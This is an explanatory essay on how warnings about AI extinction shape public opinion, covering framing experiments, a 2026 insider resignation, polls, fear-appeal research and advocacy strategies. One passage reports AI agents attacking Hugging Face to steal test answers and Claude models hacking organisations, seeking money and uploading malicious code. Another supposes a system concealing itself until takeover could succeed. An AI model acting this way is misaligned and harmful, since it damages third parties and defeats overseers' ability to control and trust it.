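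The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. The second experiment didn't use the same measure. The third also used a ten-point scale, on which it found only weak evidence of an increase. These effects are modest, but people saw only a few headlines. The experiments also compared them with people who hadn't seen any, which most before-and-after studies don't do.

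People who saw these headlines did not consistently become less concerned about present harms. In the first experiment, they rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the earlier results, found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from no change.

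People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. They rated the consequences of the two as about equally significant, which is odd because an existential catastrophe could end humanity. Perhaps some people had trouble imagining a catastrophe on that scale, or gave high scores to anything that sounded serious.

Hoes and Gilardi provide strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. But the critics' claim is partly about how institutions divide limited time, newspaper space and research money. People can rate two dangers highly at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. Testing this part of the claim would require records of how governments, editors and funders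 divide their attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which allows that it sometimes might.

The experiments also suggest that a message about extinction can rank below one about jobs in Seismic's ranking and still make people take extinction more seriously. Advocates who want people to understand that danger will probably have to mention it at some point, since none of these studies shows that a message about jobs or children makes anyone more worried about extinction.

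### Whether the effects last or lead to action

Hoes and Gilardi asked their questions right after people saw the headlines, so they couldn't tell whether the effect lasted the week. Their early experiments also measured whether people signed a petition, but their article is mostly about how people rated AI's risks and benefits. The best evidence on lasting effects and real behaviour comes from an experiment about jobs and the economy.

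For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned each person either to a control group or to read a statement by an imaginary politician. In one version, the politician predicted that AI and automation would bring new jobs and higher productivity. In another, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a third, the politician said the future was uncertain and combined the other two messages.

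In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about three points.

The researchers then gave participants a link to a real petition on Change.org. Almost 43% had said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey instead of straight after the question, so some people may have lost interest or wanted to be finished. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys like Seismic's that ask people what would make them act.

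About two months later, the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect of the statements on what policies they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, and either event could have outweighed the effect of a few paragraphs about AI. Battiston and colleagues also note that statements which mainly remind people of an issue tend to wear off sooner than ones that give them new information. A good explanation of why AI might cause extinction could therefore last longer, especially for someone who had never heard it. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but it didn't check whether the effects it measured itself did.

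None of these experiments tested whether a message about extinction still affects people weeks later, or whether it leads them to act. To settle the dispute over framing, researchers could randomly assign people to an extinction message, a jobs message or no message about AI. They could then give everyone a chance to sign a petition or write to a politician, and ask about their beliefs again a month or two later. Showing some of them counterarguments would also be useful, since people will eventually meet these outside a survey.

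Such an experiment would have to be large because so few people act. If 3% of the control group signed a petition and a message raised this to 4%, the researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 16,000 people across three groups. If the message doubled the rate to 6%, about 750 in each group would be enough. The group that read the Doomsday articles had only 97 people. In a group that size, researchers could expect about three signatures if the message had no effect and about six if it doubled the rate, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

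## How insiders' warnings and visible incidents change public attention

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and his warning reached a very large audience. It is easy to show that people noticed. But unlike in an experiment, there was no control group, so it is much harder to tell why they noticed or whether the warning changed their minds.

### The resignation and the days after it

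Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026), he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

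Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. He gave his estimate of more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

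Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That was probably a count of views, which includes repeat views and people who scrolled past. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, reported that the count was 169 million by 13 September.

Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The Pentagon rejected the warning, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment. On 12 September, the day the biggest laboratories endorsed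 a slower pace, Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but he still planned to keep building.

### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had already said much the same. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complained in a post that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post got 6.1 million views, about a twenty-eighth of Coxon's total. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about one million views in two days.

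Coxon's wording probably helped because it was easy to understand. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Sharma's letter had footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer made fun of it. Leike criticized one company's priorities. But Geoffrey Hinton had also spoken plainly about the danger when he left Google in 2023, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

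Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have become his to keep, though he still has equity in OpenAI. This makes him more believable, but it doesn't explain why his posts spread at first, because he disclosed it in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* that appeared after his announcement already had over 115 million views. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI prepared to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth, and he attracted far less attention.

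Hubinger's reply fits the timing better, since he posted it while the audience was still growing. Without it, people could have dismissed Coxon as a recent recruit with a grievance. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". Still, support from serving staff isn't always enough. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the July statement about tools for a slowdown, but that statement caused much less alarm than Hubinger's warning that AI could kill all humans.

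By September, insiders could also point to real incidents. In July, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic then checked its records and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations, beginning as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Marks cited incidents like these in his posts, which Sharma could not have done in February.

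However, most people in Engagious' August groups hadn't heard of the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents can't have done much to prepare the general public for Coxon's warning. They more likely prepared journalists, politicians and people who follow AI on X, who then passed the warning on.

Many Americans were already angry with AI companies over data centres. Lichtenberg cites several trackers that showed opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. On 18 July, protesters held 142 demonstrations in 42 states, coordinated by the conservative group Humans First. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. This anger may have made people more willing to believe the worst of the industry. But people can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without expecting extinction,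 and Lichtenberg gives no evidence that those who objected were the ones who spread Coxon's posts.

Anthropic's coming share sale gave the business press another reason to cover the story. The company had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming for a valuation close to $2 trillion. Nolan notes that its prospectus would have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones. Most of the news coverage appeared after the posts had already spread.

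Luck may also have mattered. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. In a related process, an information cascade, people copy each other because they assume others know something.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously. Each has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time and sees what everyone before them decided. If the first two take the warning seriously, the third should too, even with a hunch against it, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone later is in the same position, so their hunches no longer affect their decisions. If the first two disagree, their hunches cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people.

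When the warning is true, the first two hunches are both favourable 36% of the time and both unfavourable 16% of the time. The crowd therefore dismisses a true warning in 0.16 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 31%, of cases, and it is equally likely to accept a false one. The crowd can accept one warning and dismiss an identical one depending on who sees them first, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma.

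There is only one enormous success and a few failures to compare, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The best explanation is probably that Hubinger confirmed a blunt claim after the summer's events had made influential people ready to listen.

### Whether the alarm was marketing

Some people thought Hubinger's post was a calculated attempt to make Anthropic's products look powerful weeks before the share sale. Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about catastrophe to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that only large companies can afford to follow.

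Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios also reported that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly worried over several months. The fear predates the share sale. When AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2022, the typical answer was a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

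Resigning and accusing the company of acting irresponsibly would also be a strange way for an employee to market it. Anthropic defended its record, saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The charge of marketing is therefore weak against Coxon, but it is more plausible against the companies, because a company can profit from a fear that its employees sincerely hold.

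But sincere people can be wrong. A commentary in Fortune (2026) praised Coxon for giving up his shares but complained that he had failed to answer the most essential question. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would cut corners later, under pressure to race. He was reporting what insiders believed and predicting what they would do, not exposing any particular wrongdoing. Outsiders could learn from this that insiders were sincerely alarmed, but little about whether the alarm was justified. The summer's incidents are better evidence on that question, because investigators can examine what the agents did.

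### What changed in the polls

Pollsters can tell whether the episode changed opinion only if they asked the same question before and after it. Our World in Data notes that such comparable data on AI are rare.

Quinnipiac asked Americans in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. The March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). If the September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the change is about 4.7 points. The true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three, so a large rise is very unlikely. The share expecting more harm had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before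 any of these events.

This question isn't a good test of whether people had become more afraid of extinction, though. Someone could read Coxon's posts, become frightened about the end of the decade and still find AI useful for writing emails.

YouGov's question about whether AI will end the human race is more relevant. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The two polls are too far apart to show whether September's warnings caused the increase among liberals. There was already a gap between the parties early in 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race.

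The national figures are consistent with some effect from what happened in the summer or September. Liberals are a little over a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them should raise the national figure by about five points. But the national figure was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026. Either much of the rise among liberals came after the spring survey, or concern had fallen among moderates and people who don't describe their politics. Sampling error could also explain some of the discrepancy.

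The divergence between liberals and conservatives may have more to do with politics than with AI. People often take their views from leaders they trust, and Trump has dismissed the fears and wants the United States to win the race with China. In 2023, under a Democratic president, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals. If anger about data centres were the main cause of fear about extinction, concern should probably have risen among conservatives too, since some of them also opposed data centres. But no poll has tested these explanations directly. Cruz's reaction also shows that some prominent Republicans take the danger seriously.

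In Britain, an earlier wave of warnings seems to have led more people to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but not to expect extinction soon. YouGov (2023) found that the share who picked robots or AI from a list of possible causes rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023, shortly after AI scientists and executives signed their statement on extinction. No other cause on the list gained support between 2022 and 2023. But people were no more likely than before to expect human extinction in their lifetime; only 9–11% did.

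In Britain, the share of people who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%. The scientists' statement probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause also appeared between the two surveys.

The American comparisons have the same problem. Between Quinnipiac's polls, people could have heard about the attack on Hugging Face, protests against data centres, Coxon's resignation and the executives' support for a slowdown. Some of these could have raised concern while others lowered it. For example, executives who promise to be careful may reassure people.

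Researchers could measure the effect of the news about Coxon by using a survey that happened to be under way on 8 September and comparing people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after. This is better than asking people whether they had heard of Coxon, since those who had were probably following AI already. The comparison works if the two groups are otherwise similar, though it can measure only the effect in the first few days.

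Researchers can also survey the same people repeatedly, so that a change in the sample is not mistaken for a change of opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports two rounds of such a survey, in February–March and June–July 2026. A third round could show who changed their minds after the second, and whether liberals and conservatives changed differently.

### Whether the attention lasted

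Senators from both parties had already reacted to the episode by 12 September, so it was hard to defend the writer Claire Berlinski's dismissal of it that day as "a minor social media brouhaha". She also predicted that it would have no effect in Congress. She was responding to Josh of Arc (2026), who argued in *What the Hell Happened This Week?* that opinion was shifting. Three days later, in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge in public attention and said the executives' calls for a slowdown had added to it.

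The subject was still in the news on 7 November, when Sandle reported on researchers' support for slowing or stopping frontier AI. That month the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran headlines about the role of AI regulation in the midterm elections, a dispute between advocates, and accusations that Anthropic was being reckless as it went public. But a newsletter about AI safety would have covered these events even if most people had lost interest. The election and the share sale would also have been news without Coxon's warning, so their coverage doesn't show that the warning was still having an effect.

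About as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in October as in June, so general opinion seems to have changed little. The two polls came from different pollsters who asked different questions, which could hide a small change, but a dramatic one would probably have been visible.

The most useful follow-up would be to ask voters again for their top two issues, as The Argument did in early June, when only 6% named AI. If that share had doubled or tripled by November, it would be good evidence that September's attention had turned into a political priority. View counts on X can't show this, because people can spend an evening watching an argument about AI without ranking it above issues like healthcare or the cost of living.

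### Whether a warning incident would settle the debate

Some people who worry about extinction expect everyone else to be convinced by a warning incident, a real event that shows the danger without causing the full catastrophe. This belief has some support. Engagious found that catastrophe seemed more plausible to people who heard about the Hugging Face attack, and The Argument notes that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real.

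The summer of 2026 was a partial test of how visible incidents change public attention. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" as soon as it became public, but the attack didn't settle the debate. The Center for AI Safety thought it showed that the models were misaligned, while others blamed poor security or poor management. Some of these explanations can be true together, but they suggest different remedies. A resignation that revealed no new incident then got far more public attention than the attack. An incident seems to change public understanding only if people hear about it and someone credible explains plainly what it means.

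Even people who agree on the facts and reason well may stay divided. Suppose an incident like this is twice as likely if advanced AI will be very hard to control as it is if AI will be manageable. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that AI would be very hard to control should raise it to about 18%, and someone who began at 50% should go to about 67%. The gap between them has grown from 40 points to almost 50. The first person would need four such incidents in total, each independent of the others, to pass 50%.

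A much larger disaster would be stronger evidence and harder to ignore, but it might not produce agreement either. Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans, and they still divided along party lines over how dangerous it was and what to do about it. The widening gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction from AI makes a similar split more likely. A large warning incident also might never happen, since a system capable of taking over might avoid revealing itself until it could succeed.

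Incidents would be more useful if people agreed beforehand on what each kind would mean. OpenAI, for example, had set a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which led it to pause some work on Astra. The pause was short, and a company can always rewrite its own thresholds. But OpenAI had a standard for judging the results, while people were still arguing about what the attack on Hugging Face had shown.

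## Whether fear and hopelessness lead people to act or give up

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, the journalist Emily Forlini (2026) thought Jacob Coxon's warning was "more likely to create anxiety than change" because it was too vague for the public to act on. Psychologists have studied for decades whether frightening people leads them to act, though mostly with warnings about illness.

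### When a frightening message works

A fear appeal is a message that tries to scare people into doing something. The best-known theory of how fear appeals work is the extended parallel process model, which the communications researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how bad a danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger doesn't worry them, they ignore the message. If it does, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy).

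People who answer yes to both questions try to deal with the danger, while the others try to ease their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that someone is manipulating them. A smoker who thinks she can quit may do so after seeing a picture of a diseased lung, but one who has failed five times may stop looking at the packet. If Witte is right, a warning of extinction that offers no remedy should make frightened people stop listening.

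Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations more than milder messages or none. This is a modest effect. A random person who got the frightening message would be further in the intended direction than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing.

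The effect of frightening messages was 0.43 when they included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when they didn't. Such statements therefore seem to help, as Witte's model predicts, but frightening messages without them still had a small positive effect. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening made no measurable difference, although only 21 samples tested this.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked at the two kinds of efficacy separately, using many of the same experiments but counting only intentions and behaviour. Messages had an effect of 0.35 if they said the recommended action works and 0.18 if they didn't mention whether it works. Telling people they were able to take the action made no clear difference.

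Other researchers think even this overstates how well fear works. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. They found only six, and in those, fear changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances".

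Six studies are not much evidence for such a strong conclusion, but the critics are right that researchers seldom measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the frightening message made no difference.

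Both sides expect a frightening message to work better when it includes a believable remedy. They disagree about whether fear alone helps a little or not at all.

A believable remedy is harder to offer for extinction than for tetanus. A vaccine protects the person who gets it, but a letter to a senator helps only if many other people write and governments respond. Suppose a million letters would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point, and a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 20 points. The letters would then cut the risk by 0.2 points, an average of two in a billion per letter. That is almost nothing to someone who only wants to protect herself, but in a world of eight billion people, each letter would save an expected 16 lives.

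Advocates may therefore do better to appeal to people's concern for others and show that others are acting too. The fear-appeal research contains few comparable cases. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, messages about the environment and society had an effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. This may be because people doubt that their own actions will make much difference to the environment.

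### Whether reminders of death make people stop listening

Terror management theory gives a different reason to expect warnings of extinction to fail. According to the theory, people control their fear of death through self-esteem and beliefs that make life seem meaningful. When reminded of death, they first push the thought away, then a few minutes later defend their existing view of the world more strongly.

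In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, they all rate the writer of an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that people who wrote about death will give harsher ratings.

Trippenbach and colleagues, in whose survey for the Seismic Foundation extinction ranked below jobs and children, use this theory to argue against extinction messages. They think a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will get people's attention but then make them defensive, so that most dismiss it. They also think people who already work on AI safety are unusual in being able to respond well to such a message, and that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

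However, large studies have failed to reproduce some of the theory's main results. In Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people. The average effect was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. In an account published by the Center for Open Science, the researchers said that the field now needed a convincing demonstration of the basic effect, but that it might still appear in certain political climates or during catastrophes.

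*Not so terrifying after all* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported five more failures. In the first study, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Their later answers did not differ measurably from those of people who had written about dental pain. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, but of all these experiments, it came closest to testing a message about extinction.

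In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad also failed to find the expected effect on patriotism, first in 101 Norwegians and then in 784 Americans. In *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects*, Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) examined the related idea that people reminded of death follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The published results gave an effect of 0.34. Correcting for researchers' tendency to publish only successes gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15.

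Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed one part of the theory, that researchers can get people to think about death, in a study of 3,447 people in 11 countries. This finding doesn't show that people then become defensive.

Most of these experiments tested whether people defend their country or values, not whether they reject a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results are more relevant to whether people reject warnings. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, it was 0.16 for messages that used the word "death" and 0.34 for messages that didn't. This gives Trippenbach and colleagues some support, but the margins of error overlap, the two sets of messages covered different subjects, and even the messages that mentioned death moved people in the intended direction. After more than two weeks, the effects were 0.35 for messages that used the word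 and 0.46 for messages that didn't.

Some of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples fit the theory badly. They report that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, while people responded strongly to news about Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. They also say that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed public opinion because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War.

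People paid attention to both stories even though they are full of death. Trippenbach and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which is that people find it hard to care about something unlike anything they have experienced. If so, advocates can mention extinction, but they need to help people picture how it could happen.

### What people do when they think it is too late

Climate change offers the closest evidence on hopelessness, because people have argued for years about whether warnings of doom make the public give up. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". People can evidently agree with this and still go to school, vote and protest, so the answer alone is little evidence of whether they have given up.

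It seems to matter why people are pessimistic. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019) surveyed Americans about climate change. Those who doubted that people were doing enough were more likely to support climate policies and take political action, while those who thought humans couldn't affect the outcome were less likely to do either. But fatalism may not have caused the inaction, since people who don't want to act have a reason to believe that acting is useless.

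Experiments can separate cause from effect, but their results are mixed. For *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article about global warming that ended either with terrible consequences or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical of global warming after reading the version that ended with terrible consequences. This supports including possible solutions in warnings, although the sample was small and came from one university.

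In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) report that people who read encouraging news about carbon emissions saw less risk, felt less distress and were less motivated to reduce emissions than people who read discouraging news. The encouraging news didn't make them feel more able to solve the problem, though its supporters would expect it to.

The largest test is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), in which Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tried 11 interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to cause negative emotions increased people's willingness to share information on social media the most, by about 12%. But no intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several got them to do less. Gloomy messages may therefore spread well without leading to much effort,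 as many alarming posts about AI do.

These studies suggest that advocates can safely be pessimistic about what governments and companies are doing, but should be more careful not to convince people that nothing would work. None of the studies shows that hearing a high probability of disaster makes people give up. Unlike extinction, climate change is also a matter of degree, so a campaigner can always say that 2.5 degrees of warming is better than 3. People can still reduce the probability of extinction, but a lower probability is harder to picture than a cooler summer.

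There is little direct evidence about AI. In The Argument's poll, people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank AI as a top issue, but that doesn't show they felt resigned. People in the Seismic Foundation's research described technological change as something that happens to them. In the same research, 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This suggests that many people feel powerless, but not that warnings made them feel that way.

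In the experiment on AI and jobs that offered people a real petition, far more people said they would sign than did. The experiment didn't test whether hopelessness caused this gap. Researchers could learn more by asking people who think extinction is likely whether anyone could prevent it, whether their own actions could help, and what they have done about it in the past month. They could then see whether, among people with equally high estimates, those who think extinction can be prevented act differently from those who don't.

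### Two ways to warn about extinction

An advocate could say, "We will probably all die," or, "We will die unless this is stopped, and here is how." Both messages are frightening, but only the second offers a remedy. If the results from health messages carried over to AI, the second would have about twice the effect on what people intend to do (0.35 compared with 0.18). The first would probably still help, mostly by making people take the danger seriously.

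The second message works only if people believe in the remedy. A listener who hears "We need an international treaty" learns what governments should do, but may doubt both that they will agree and that a phone call would help. A better version would include how inspectors could count chips, the name of a bill or a vote, and how many other people have already called. Asking for one specific action may also help, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended doing something once and 0.21 when they recommended doing it repeatedly. But that comparison was between different experiments, and one vaccination may solve a problem in a way that one call to a senator does not.

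Coxon urged his former colleagues to call for different conditions, so his warning was closer to the second message for them than for everyone else. Other people filled that gap by telling the public to call their legislators. Frightened people need to be able to find the remedy quickly, though it doesn't have to be in the same post as the warning.

### Whether to state a high estimate

Some advocates think extinction is more likely than not. If saying so discourages people, these advocates may be tempted to give a lower probability than they believe.

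They can often avoid the problem by saying what their estimate depends on. Suppose Elena thinks the risk is 80% if the race to superintelligence continues and 20% if there is a treaty, and she gives a treaty a 10% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%. She could honestly say that everyone will probably die, or that a treaty would cut the risk from 80% to 20%. The second is more useful because it identifies something people could change. She would mislead people if she implied that a treaty was likely, or if she answered 20% when asked for her overall estimate.

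The evidence that high estimates make people give up is weak, so if Elena gave a number lower than her real estimate of 74%, she would be lying for a doubtful benefit. The best argument for giving the lower number is that hearing 74% could make enough people give up that a treaty becomes less likely. Her honesty would then have helped to cause the disaster she fears, and someone who judges actions only by their results might think she should lie.

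Lying would also mislead anyone who uses her estimate to decide whether to change careers, have children or support a costly policy. If worried experts all halved their numbers, nobody could tell how worried they were, and once people found out, they would trust even the experts' honest statements less. Critics already suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger for profit, and evidence that campaigners adjust their estimates for effect would make all such warnings easier to dismiss.

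Doctors used to face a similar choice. In 1961, Donald Oken found that about 90% of the American doctors he surveyed preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, often because they feared patients would lose hope. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Treatments had improved, and doctors had also come to accept that patients have their own decisions to make. A good doctor still chooses when to tell a patient, explains the options and doesn't begin with a survival rate.

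Advocates can take the same care. They don't have to put a number in every message, and they should be gentler with a frightened teenager than with a senator. When they do give a number, they should say what outcome and period it covers and that other informed people give very different numbers.

Offering a remedy is harder for an advocate who thinks even a treaty would fail, because they can't honestly recommend something they don't believe in. They can still say what they think, but they should make clear whether they mean that nothing could work or that governments won't try, since people can still try to change what governments do.

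## The strategies advocates use, and what each assumes

Advocates who want governments or companies to act on the danger disagree about whom they need to persuade. Some collect experts' signatures, some visit legislators, some organise voters and some appeal to the companies' staff. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes many perspectives instead of two sides, and Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) counts six factions in American AI politics.

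### Expert statements

Some advocates publish expert statements, which are short texts signed by eminent people. They assume that politicians and journalists will take a danger seriously once they see who believes it is real.

The Future of Life Institute published the first of these open letters to get worldwide attention in March 2023. It called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 experts signed, including Bengio, who warned two months later that the race was turning into "a vicious circle". The letter made headlines but didn't slow the industry, according to The Decoder. Its signatories had no way to make any company stop, and one of them, Elon Musk, was setting up a new AI company at the time.

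In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign its one-sentence statement on extinction. Signing was easy because it didn't commit them to anything, but the statement has still been useful to advocates. More than three years later, the safety researcher Joe Benton cited the three signatures as evidence that fear of extinction is not a fringe view inside the companies (*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

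The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its new statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement had over 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed it (Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)), but the heads of the three leading companies did not.

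The people best able to carry out a statement's demands therefore signed the one that contained none. Statements are a good way to show that a belief is respectable, but this helps less once most journalists and politicians know it is. Adding names also doesn't help a government work out how to enforce a ban.

### Books, films and online video

For decades, Yudkowsky and Soares concentrated on persuading researchers and treated the public as a distraction. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes their book tour as a sharp change of course. They hope readers will start to talk openly about extinction, and that politicians who already worry in private will then feel able to say so and negotiate a ban. In a 2025 essay, Soares argued that officials respond better to advocates who state the danger plainly than to those who sound embarrassed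 by it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development by September. The meeting may have helped, but Sanders had campaigned against powerful corporations for decades, and Coxon's warning had just made the subject unavoidable.

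A successful book can also persuade people to do the opposite of what its author wants. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and according to Transformer, it helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Readers who learn that a technology could decide humanity's future may conclude that they should build it before someone worse does.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows an imaginary company month by month as AI takes over more of the company's research. In one of its two endings, the company keeps racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people survive. The group assumed that readers would find the danger more believable if they could see each step. Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario, and a video version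 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours got millions of views.

*The AI Doc*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas in March 2026, was meant for people who would never read a forecast. Co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asked worried and optimistic experts and the heads of several AI companies what kind of world his child would live in. Other advocates train people who already have an audience. The Frame Fellowship, for example, is an eight-week programme for people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

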